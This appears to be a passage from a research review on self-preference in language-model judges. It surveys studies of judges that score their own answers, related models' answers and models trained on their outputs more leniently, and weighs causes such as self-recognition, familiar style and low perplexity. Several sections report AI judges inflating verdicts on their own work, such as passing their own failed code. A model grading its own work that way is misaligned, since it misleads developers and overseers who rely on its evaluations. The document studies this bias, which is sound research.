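All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The raw win rate, in the right-hand column, is a poor guide to this bias because it ignores how the other judges ranked the same answers. The two Qwen models rarely put their own answers ahead of a rival's, but still ranked them higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 almost always put its own answer first, although the panel as a whole also ranked its answers best.

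Opus had less room than GPT-5.6 Sol to raise its own rank, so its smaller figure does not show that it is a fairer judge. The other judges placed Opus's answers at about 2.0 on average, so it could have gained at most about one place by ranking itself first every time, and it gained 0.97. They placed Sol's answers at about 4.7 on average, so Sol could have gained about 3.7 places.

If developers compare only scores, a judge that favours its own answers can appear to be hard on them. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. This is presumably because it marked all answers strictly, and other models' answers more strictly than its own.

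The average bias was about the same (+1.26) when Ansari and colleagues removed the scoring criteria from the prompt, and about half as large in 200 simulated consultations. The measure is slightly inflated because each of the other judges also moves its own answer up, which pushes the rest down. If all eight judges had the same bias, a true value of 1.07 places would appear as 1.22. A more serious limitation is that the panel might be wrong. A model that knows more about a disease could write a better answer and also be the only judge to recognise that it is better. Doctors had not finished their blinded review when the study came out.

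### Checking the verdicts with a program

Pombal and colleagues tested 12 judges on rubrics, using two tasks for which a program can determine whether a verdict is correct. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions that a program can verify, such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and each criterion is a test that the submitted code passes or fails. Each judge graded answers from all 12 models, including its own.

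A judge that wrongly passes many of its own failures may be lenient with everyone, so the measure is a ratio:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failed criteria that the judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failed criteria that it passes

One measure of self-preference is the rate at which a judge passes its own failed answers, divided by the rate at which it passes other models' failed answers. A judge that passes 30% of its own and 20% of the others' has a ratio of 1.5, and a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The second rate excludes models related to the judge, since the judge may favour those too.

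Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. No program can check those criteria, so the reference was the majority vote of five judges from different model families. In the table, a dagger marks ratios whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54† | 1.16† |
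| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.03† |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08† | 1.03 | 1.10† |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 1.17† | 0.80† |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34† | 0.71† |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 | 2.21† | 0.96† |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.06† |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30† | 0.83 | 1.12† |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97† | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15† | 1.54† |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71† | 0.90† |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78† | 0.93 |

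Objective criteria do not prevent self-preference. On IFEval, which tests objective requirements such as whether a text contains a comma, Qwen 3 235B wrongly passed 80% of its own failures and 62% of other models' failures.

GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench, even though 97% of its verdicts there were correct. It wrongly passed 38% of its own failures (128 of 337) but only 1.9% of other models' failures, and this small denominator makes the ratio large. The 128 errors on its own code hardly affect its accuracy because they are about 0.2% of the nearly 70,000 verdicts it gave.

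Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrongly passed 38% of its own failures. Its ratio is only 1.71 because it passed 22% of others' failures too. Subtracting the two rates instead of dividing them gives a gap of 36 percentage points for GPT-5, 20 for Llama 4 Maverick and 16 for Haiku. GPT-5 still shows the strongest self-preference, but it no longer looks 12 times as biased as Haiku.

On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 could easily be due to chance. Its answers failed only 32 criteria, and as judge it wrongly passed seven of them, or 22%, compared with 15% for other models. If it had wrongly passed five, the ratio would have been about 1.05. The confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53, which is compatible with strong self-preference, no self-preference, or a bias against itself.

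GPT-5's failures on LiveCodeBench might also be harder to spot than those of weaker models. To check, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B, so difficulty seems to explain part of the ratio of 20, but far from all of it.

On HealthBench, six judges favoured their own answers and four scored their own answers more harshly than those of other models. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the reference vote did, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own nearly 11 points higher. Either gap would be enough to reorder a leaderboard. The bias was greater on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy.

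The HealthBench ratios depend partly on the reference. GPT-oss-120B was one of the five voters, so its own leniency influenced the standard it was measured against. When Pombal and colleagues removed it from the vote, its ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26. The ratios also depend on the comparison models. Claude Haiku's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13 when they compared its answers only with others of similar quality, while Qwen 3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95. GPT-5's ratio stayed well above 1 under both checks.

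Self-preference also depends on the judging format. On IFEval, it was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they used a rubric, and about the same whether they used a rubric or scored answers directly. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge can identify and favour its own answer more easily when a rival's is next to it. They left out GPT-5 and the Claude models because of the cost, so this comparison covers only open-weight judges. If the pattern holds more widely, preference pairs labelled by comparing answers are more exposed to self-preference than rewards based on rubrics.

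### Favouritism or a mistake?

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the self-preference in capable models is legitimate. They had 11 models judge their own answers against those of seven fixed rivals in mathematics, factual knowledge and coding. In mathematics, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5 72B picked its own, that choice was right 96.6% of the time. Models that did better on a task picked their own answers more often, but they were also better at identifying the correct answer.

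When its own answer was wrong and the rival's was correct, however, Qwen2.5 72B still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. This is compatible with the previous finding, because the judge's answers are usually correct, but it seldom chooses the rival's when they aren't.

Even this doesn't prove favouritism, because the same mistaken belief can lead a model to write a wrong answer and then to prefer it as a judge. Suppose a model has learned, wrongly, that bread goes stale in the fridge because the air there is dry. It will write an answer giving dry air as the cause and then prefer that answer to the correct one about starch. But it would probably have preferred the dry-air answer whoever had written it.

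In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. If the judge votes for its own losing answer 40% of the time and for the substitute 35% of the time, only the five-point difference counts as self-preference. When they applied this control to the set-ups of four earlier studies, including both by Chen and colleagues, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

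Some self-preference remained after the subtraction. On AlpacaEval's chat prompts, Gemma 2 9B voted for its own losing answers 43.5% of the time, and 22.9 points of that remained. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure dropped from 39.1% to 6.8 points. On a reading comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B's figure after the subtraction was −7.6 points, meaning it preferred other models' wrong answers to its own.

If a judge labels its own answers for training, a mistake and favouritism can produce the same wrong label, but they need different remedies. A judge from another developer may not favour the policy's answers, but it can still accept the false claim that dry air makes bread stale. Correcting that error requires a judge that can identify the right answer or a program that can check it.

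Some judges favour their own answers by more than quality can explain. The evidence is strongest for GPT-5 on code, where a program checks correctness and the bias persists on tests that other models also failed. The evidence does not support the claim that all judges do so. All eight judges in the medical study favoured themselves, but the study measured this relative to a panel of other models, on one kind of question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was biased against itself on chat prompts in Yang and colleagues' test, was close to neutral on IFEval, and clearly favoured itself on code. Llama 4 Maverick favoured its own code but not its own medical advice. Developers therefore need to test a judge on the kind of task it will grade.

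### Do stronger models judge themselves more fairly?

Larger models looked fairer in the DBG results, but the smallest may have scored high because it couldn't tell which answer was better. Chen, Wang and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with Llama 3.1 70B. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. If a model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time and it picks winners at random, it will choose its own answers 50% of the time and get a DBG score of 42 without any favouritism.

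Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the answers and gold judgments from that study with their own control, which subtracts a judge's votes for other models' losing answers. The table shows how strongly Qwen2.5 models of different sizes favoured their own losing answers on AlpacaEval, before and after this subtraction.

| Parameters | Vote for own losing answer | Remaining after control (points) |
|---|---|---|
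| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The control reverses the trend. The smallest model's 49.8% is almost exactly chance, and its self-preference disappears. The larger models vote for their losing answers less often, but more of those votes reflect a preference specific to their own text.

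Other comparisons don't show that more capable models judge more fairly either. Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference, and in the medical study the models' ranking by bias did not match their ranking by answer quality. When Pombal and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort on IFEval, its judging accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

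A stronger judge can still produce fewer wrong labels, because its own answer is less often the worse one. If a weak model's answer is worse in 60 of 100 pairs and it picks its own answer in 40% of those, it produces 24 wrong labels. A strong model whose answer is worse in only 10 pairs produces eight, even if it picks its own answer in 80% of them. But those eight labels are on questions the strong model gets wrong, and if it trains on its own verdicts, those answers most need correcting.

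## Do judges favour related models?

A developer can avoid self-preference by using a judge that wrote none of the answers, but that judge may still not be independent of the model it grades. The two may belong to the same family or make the same mistakes, or the judge may have written the text the model was trained on. Any of these ties could lead the judge to favour the model for reasons other than quality.

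### Same family: compare judges, not candidates

To separate family preference from self-preference, Awuni and colleagues never showed a judge its own answers. Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 each supplied a judge and a set of answers to 194 prompts. Every judge compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges).

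An answer earns 1 point if it wins in both orders, 0 if it loses in both, and 0.5 if the winner changes with the order. A judge's support for a family is the family's average score over these comparisons. Each comparison splits one point between two answers, so a judge's support for the four families always adds up to 2.

One simple way to look for bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its average support for the others. By this comparison, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased, since it gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and those of the other three families an average of 0.460, a gap of 16 points. The Yi judge looks fair, since it gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501.

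This comparison ignores the quality of the answers. The three judges from other families gave Qwen's answers 0.544 and Yi's 0.421, so Qwen's answers were probably better. Comparing different judges' scores for the same answers removes this difference. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620, which is 7.6 points more than the other judges gave them. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497, also 7.6 points more. The two judges favoured their own families equally, but Yi's lower-scoring answers hid the effect in the first comparison.

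A little algebra shows why this works. Write a judge's support for a candidate as 0.5 + q + e, where q is the candidate's average advantage across the panel and e is the extra support from this particular judge. The q values of the four candidates add up to zero, and so do the e values along any row or column of the judge-by-candidate table. For a judge and its own family:

- Comparing candidates under one judge: (0.5 + q + e) − (0.5 − (q + e)/3) = 4/3 × (q + e)
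- Comparing judges on one candidate: (0.5 + q + e) − (0.5 + q − e/3) = 4/3 × e

Only the second difference is independent of q. The last two columns of the table give the two methods' results in percentage points.

| Family | Support from own family's judge | Average support from other judges | Lead over other candidates | Lift over other judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | +16.0 | +7.6 |
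| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | about +6 | +8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | about +6 | +3.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.4 | +7.6 |

The lead over other candidates correlates strongly with answer quality (0.95), but the lift does not. The lift is positive for all four families.

The lift averages 6.7 points across families, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. About 5 of these points are support beyond what a neutral judge would give, since own-family support averages 0.551 and would average 0.500 on a panel without family preference. The rest arises because the other judges also favour their own families, which leaves less support for other families.

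### How solid is the family effect?

As in the medical study, a judge might be the only one to notice a real strength in the answers it favours. Awuni and colleagues checked this on 248 pairs of answers for which two human annotators had agreed on a verdict. Coming from the judge's model family raised an answer's odds of winning by about 45%, or 47% after controlling for the human verdict, so quality as people see it did not explain the effect.

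Answer length and a general measure of similarity in meaning and style didn't explain the lift either. That measure misses specifics such as the use of lists, so part of the lift could still come from judges favouring a layout that their family shares. Text from a judge's own family is also easier for the judge to predict, which may account for much of the lift.

The size of the effect depends on the prompts and on which pairs are counted. It was 7.7 points on prompts from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval but 3.9 on WildBench, which collects harder requests from real users. It was 21.1 points on pairs where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. Pairs where the verdict changed with the order lower the main estimate, but the consistent pairs are not a representative sample, because they include many of Qwen's verdicts and few of Gemma's.

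Answer quality can also affect the overall lift, which is the average support from own-family judges minus the average from outsiders. Quality cancels out only if every family counts on both sides. When Awuni and colleagues removed the Qwen judge, the overall lift fell from 6.7 to 3.7 points, a larger drop than for any other judge. Qwen does not seem to drive the result, because the lifts of the other three families average 6.5 points. Without the Qwen judge, Qwen's strong answers raise only the outsiders' average, which shrinks the difference.

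A lift of this size can change the result of a close contest. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a panel balanced across the families.

### Other judges, other tasks

Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT and Claude judges overrated related models, as shown by a positive term for those models in the regression they used to measure self-preference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, overrated both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Llama and Mistral judges showed no such preference. This fits reasonably well with the four-family panel, where Llama had the smallest lift.

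The evidence on Qwen is less consistent. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, had Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B compare feedback on short stories, some of it from smaller models of the same families. The Gemma judge preferred its own family's feedback 3.8 points more often than the other judges did, and the Llama judge 2.6 points more often, but the Qwen judge preferred its own family's feedback 2.8 points less often.

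These are the same three models that served as the large judges in the four-family panel, so the judge alone cannot explain why Qwen's preference changed sign. The change may come from the task, the candidates, or both. Stahl and colleagues had trained some of the small models with GRPO to write more constructive feedback, which could have moved their text away from the family's usual style. The change could also be due to chance, since Stahl and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the three differences. A family preference measured on chat prompts doesn't necessarily carry over to another kind of text.

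For current models, the best evidence comes from the medical study, whose eight judges form four families of two. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their own family's two answers, on average, 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it cannot isolate family preference. Still, a rough calculation suggests that judges also favoured the related model's answer. Half of the rankings in the average are of the judge's own answer, where the bias was about 1.2 places. If judges had treated their relative like any other model, the family average would be close to 0.6 instead of 1.27.

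A smaller comparison in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found little favouritism. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 graded explanations of how parts of a neural network work. The GPT judge scored GPT's descriptions lower than the Gemini judge did (0.48 against 0.58), but the Gemini judge also scored Claude's descriptions higher (0.68 against 0.59), so the gap mostly reflects the Gemini judge's general leniency. On a second measure, task accuracy, each judge scored its own model 0.05 or 0.06 higher than the other judge did. Neither difference changed the overall ranking by much.

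### Models that make the same mistakes

Family names are a crude guide to how similar two models are. Models from different companies may have learned from largely the same web pages, and two generations of one family may behave quite differently. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured similarity directly, by how much more often two models give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, than expected from their accuracy.

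Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% and they would pick the same wrong option on another 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), so they would agree on 65.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (80 − 65.3)/(100 − 65.3) = 0.42. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

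Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar the models were. Nine judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without seeing the correct ones.

The judges passed more answers from models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Qwen2.5 72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51%, compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen).

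More accurate models also tend to resemble a capable judge more, because both give the correct answer more often, so Goel and colleagues recalculated the correlation after adjusting for each model's accuracy. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and was statistically significant for all of them. The correlation was generally weaker for large judges. For Llama 3.1, it fell from 0.65 with the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.45 with the 70-billion one, although for Gemma 2 it was 0.65 at both sizes.

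Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves, but shared mistakes can produce it without any favouritism, just as they can with self-preference. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and passes any answer that matches its own. Two models each get 60 right:

- Model A's correct answers are all on questions that the judge also gets right, and A repeats 15 of the judge's mistakes. It passes on 60 + 15 = 75 questions.
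- Model B gets 10 questions right that the judge gets wrong, and repeats only 5 of the judge's mistakes. It passes on 50 + 5 = 55 questions.

The models are equally accurate, but the judge scores A 20 points higher because it rewards A's mistakes and penalises B for correct answers that the judge could not have given itself.

A policy can learn less from a judge that shares its mistakes. Goel and colleagues found a related pattern when they trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. Across 12 pairs of models, the strong model gained more on tasks where the two were less alike, presumably because the weaker model's labels then contained information the strong model lacked.

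Choosing a judge from another company may not provide that difference. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the measurement is worth repeating on current ones.

### When the judge wrote the training data

Models from different developers can also be related if one is built from parts of the other or learned from text the other wrote. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found signs of both among 12 models that describe images. The models wrote 54,000 captions and scored one another's, producing about 1.3 million scores. Koyama and colleagues adjusted these for each judge's leniency and for how well each model's captions scored overall.

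Four of the models use a Qwen language model as their base, including Molmo, which comes from the Allen Institute for AI rather than from Qwen's developer, Alibaba. When these four judged one another, nine of the 12 possible preferences were positive. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, favoured two successors. One reuses LLaVA-1.5's training data and the component that connects images to text, and the other learned partly from captions by a later LLaVA model. The adjustment gives every model's results the same spread, so these figures show the direction of a preference but not its size in points. Koyama and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 favoured each other, although no documented link between them explains this.

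A controlled experiment can create such a relation on purpose. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when one model writes the training data for a second model, the student, and a judge related to the first model then grades the student. They use "preference leakage" for the resulting inflation of the student's score. The judge and the data's author can be related in three ways:

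- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because a developer fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's text.
- They belong to the same family.

The student itself can come from an unrelated developer. In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, separately on each set of answers. They chose versions not yet trained to follow instructions, so that the students would not already have another model's habits. This produced three students from each base model, differing only in which model had written their training data. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the students in pairs on two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

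### Working out a leakage score

Suppose student A learned from model A and student B from model B. Student A wins 60% of their contests when model A judges and 45% when model B does. Student B therefore wins 40% under model A and 55% under model B.

Student A averages 52.5% over the two judges, and its own teacher scores it 7.5 points higher, which is 14.3% of the average. Student B averages 47.5%, and its teacher also scores it 7.5 points higher, which is 15.8% of the average. The preference leakage score is the mean of 14.3% and 15.8%, or about 15%.

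The score is close to the gap between the two judges' verdicts (here 60 − 45 = 15 points) when the students are about equally good. The same gap gives a higher score when the students are less evenly matched. If student A averaged 80% and the judges were only 10 points apart, the score would be (5/80 + 5/20)/2 = 15.6%, slightly higher than for the 15-point gap here. A single score also cannot be used to tell which judge is biased.

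The table gives the average scores over both benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from an additional experiment.

| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
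| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Leakage is common here but not universal. Gemini appears in all three of the highest-scoring pairs. In a comparison with human verdicts on 100 questions, it also showed the strongest preference for its own students, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

A score near zero, like that of GPT-4o and Llama, means only that the two judges agree about the student models, which could be because neither is biased or because both have the same bias.

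Li and colleagues then varied the relation between judge and teacher, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation between the data's author and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The author learned from the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The author learned from the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, close versions (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
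| Same family, distant versions (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The inheritance results are the most surprising. A Mistral student of GPT-4o wrote answers to a new set of prompts, and a second Mistral model learned from those answers. GPT-4o wrote none of the second student's fine-tuning data, but the score was almost as high as for a direct student. A developer who trains on text from an open model may therefore produce a model related to a judge without knowing it.

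The low score for distant versions is harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro may share fewer preferences with their successors, as Li and colleagues suggest, but they are also weaker judges. If their verdicts are more random, that would push both win rates towards 50% and lower the score.

### Learning from text and learning from labels

Developers usually mix data from many sources. Li and colleagues replaced part of the 30,000 examples with human writing or answers from various other models, leaving 10% to 70% from the teacher. Leakage grew with the teacher's share and had no threshold below which it disappeared.

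The training method made a larger difference. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers gave the 23.6% above, whereas DPO gave 5.2%. Putting four of the teacher's answers in the student's prompt as examples, without training, gave −2.7%.

Li and colleagues attribute the lower DPO score to the method, since training on pairs may lead a model to memorise less. But the experiment also changed what the teacher provided. In the DPO version, the student first learned from human-written answers, and the teacher then only labelled pairs of existing answers, so the student was not trained on any text the teacher wrote. A label passes on much less of the teacher's style than a full answer does, and that alone could explain the lower score.

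The DPO result is more relevant to alignment training, where judges normally label pairs. The score of 5.2% suggests that training a student on a judge's labels can make that judge favour it more, but the evidence is weak. It comes from one student model and one pair of teachers, and rewording the judging prompt shifted some scores in the main experiment by six to ten points.

### Can judges tell which students are theirs?

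A judge might inflate the score of its student, a model trained on its data, because it recognises its own influence. Li and colleagues asked judges whether an answer came from their student, and the judges were right between 41% and 53% of the time, which is about chance. When asked to choose which of two answers came from their student, they were right between 30% and 52% of the time.

The students' answers did contain traces of their teachers. BERT, a much smaller and older language model, was trained to identify which of the three teachers a student had learned from and was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. So a judge can favour features without recognising them as its own, and asking a judge whether it recognises the author is a poor test for leakage.

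To find out which features matter, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers before judging. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, neutralising the style reduced the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, neutralising the format reduced it to 9.8%, and even changing only the wording reduced it to 11.2%. Some of the reduction probably occurred because any rewriting by a single model makes the answers more alike, whichever feature it targets. For the Llama and Gemini pair, changing the wording had almost no effect (18.8% to 18.2%), while neutralising the style or format lowered the score by about four points.

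Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions, which have a definite answer, and higher on writing and programming. This fits with judges preferring style to substance. Open-ended tasks, where developers most need model judges, are therefore also the most exposed to leakage.

### Measuring resemblance and calling it progress

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on data from GPT-4o and, separately, on data from Gemini 1.5, then compared the two resulting models on AlpacaEval. Each judge favoured the model trained on its own data. The model trained on GPT-4o's data won 55.1% of the contests when GPT-4o was the judge, but only 36.8% when Gemini was. A developer who used only one of these judges to choose between the data sources could not tell how much of the winner's lead came from better answers and how much from resemblance to the judge.

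The same thing can happen when a developer tests a model before and after training. If the training data comes from a model related to the judge, the trained model's score can rise because its answers now look more like the judge's. For example, a Qwen judge would be a poor choice for testing the DPO stage of Olmo 3's reasoning model, because Qwen3 32B generated the preferred answers.

A benchmark used to choose a judge can itself favour the model that wrote its test material. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks 21 judges on pairs of conversations that a language model writes. With GPT-5.5 as the writer, GPT-5.5 ranked second as a judge and Claude Opus 4.7 eleventh. When Opus wrote the conversations, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times, although it had written neither set.

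A simple precaution is to exclude judges from the same company as the model under test. *CoEval* (2026) describes a panel that does this. Applying the rule changed no rankings and moved scores by at most 0.016, so family preference may matter little when a panel is already diverse. But the rule doesn't cover models related through training data. If a Mistral model were trained on GPT-4o's answers, GPT-4o would stay on the panel because the two come from different companies. To exclude it, a developer would need to know where the Mistral model's training data came from, and many published models don't disclose that.

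## Why do judges favour familiar text?

Judges can favour their own answers, related models' answers and the answers of models trained on their text, even when they aren't told who wrote each answer, so something in the text must affect the verdict. A judge might recognise its own writing and score it higher as a result. It might give higher scores to any text it finds easy to predict, whoever wrote it. Or it might give higher scores to certain layouts, phrasings and conclusions that it also uses in its own writing. These explanations are hard to separate because a model's own text usually fits all three.

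### Does the judge recognise its own writing?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. The researchers showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B pairs of news summaries, one written by the model itself and the other by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked each model which summary was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time without training for the task, compared with 50% for guessing.

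Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose too. Across all the fine-tuned versions, this preference increased roughly linearly with accuracy.

Fine-tuning does not appear to have improved the models' summaries, so better writing is unlikely to explain this. Judges chose the fine-tuned models' summaries over the original ones only about 46% of the time. Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and found the same relationship between self-recognition and self-preference in those models.

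That last result may have another explanation. Fine-tuning for recognition made the models more confident whenever they chose between two summaries, which could raise both recognition and preference without either causing the other. For example, if a model gives its own summary a 55% chance of being the one it wrote and a 55% chance of being the better one, greater confidence could raise both figures to 80%.

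The evidence from individual pairs is mixed. On one of the two news datasets, fine-tuning raised the correlation between recognising a summary and preferring it from 0.41 to 0.74 in GPT-3.5, but lowered it from 0.73 to 0.58 in Llama 2. Llama 2 also reversed 89% of its original preferences when the summaries swapped places, so its results are weak evidence. Panickssery and colleagues say that their experiments support the causal claim but do not prove it.

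Pombal and colleagues later asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each answer. They then grouped the judges' own answers by the judge's yes-or-no reply and calculated the self-preference ratio for each group, where 1 means no bias.

| Task | Judge says it wrote the answer | Judge says it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Medical advice (HealthBench) | 1.01 | 0.78 |
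| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On code, the judges were lenient towards work they claimed as their own and harsh towards their own work when they did not claim it. On IFEval, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even the large gap on code doesn't show that recognition causes the leniency, since a judge may claim a program because it looks right.

A judge can also favour related text without recognising it. In the preference leakage experiments, judges inflated their students' scores but could not tell which students were theirs.

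### Do names make a difference?

If a judge favours its answers because it can identify them as its own, printing the author's name above each answer should strengthen the bias. Ansari and colleagues tested this on 200 of their medical questions by having the same eight judges rank the same answers with and without names.

The bias was slightly weaker with names than without them. Without names, judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.24 places higher than the other judges did, compared with 1.15 places with names. The drop of 0.09 places (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.15) is about 8% of the bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro's bias fell the most, from 0.78 to 0.54, while Qwen 3.5 122B's rose by 0.02. After a correction for testing eight judges, only Claude Opus 5's drop of 0.11 was statistically significant.

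Ansari and colleagues conclude that hiding names does very little to reduce self-preference, but in their data the bias was slightly larger when names were hidden. One possible reason is that names give every judge the same extra information. If seeing the name Claude Opus leads all eight judges to rank its answers higher, their rankings will move closer together, and a judge's ranking of its own answer is likely to differ less from the panel's.

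This result does not rule out silent recognition, because a label adds no information if the judge already recognises its own style. Labels can also matter in other experiments. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on two summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary falsely labelled as theirs on one dataset, but showed no clear change on the other. Summaries in the first dataset are one sentence of at most 30 words, while those in the second are three or four lines long. Labels may have more influence when there is little text to judge.

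### Does predictable text score higher?

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The logarithm of that probability is the token's log-probability, which is 0 for a token with probability 1 and more negative for less likely tokens. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is for the model, and is calculated as exp(−average log-probability). It is 2 if the model gave every token in the text a 50% chance and 4 if it gave every token a 25% chance.

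Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges prefer their own text because they favour text with low perplexity, and a model's own text is usually the least surprising to it. They used pairs of chatbot answers on which people had already voted. For each judge, they grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared the judge's choices with the human votes in each group.

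Four of the six judges in this analysis, including both versions of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. Several Llama models also did in a follow-up. At the same difference in perplexity, all the judges except Dolly and StableLM, two weak early models, chose an answer about equally often whether or not they had written it.

GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of the eight judges in the study, but Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain its perplexities. They suspect that style explains its bias. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 only gave the list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Familiarity could explain GPT-4's choice, or it may have learned to favour such disclaimers.

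### Familiarity and the family effect

In a more recent test with the four-family panel, Awuni and colleagues measured how well each judge could predict the first 400 characters of every answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, equivalent to perplexities of about 2 and 4. A typical token was therefore about twice as probable to the judge when the answer came from its own family.

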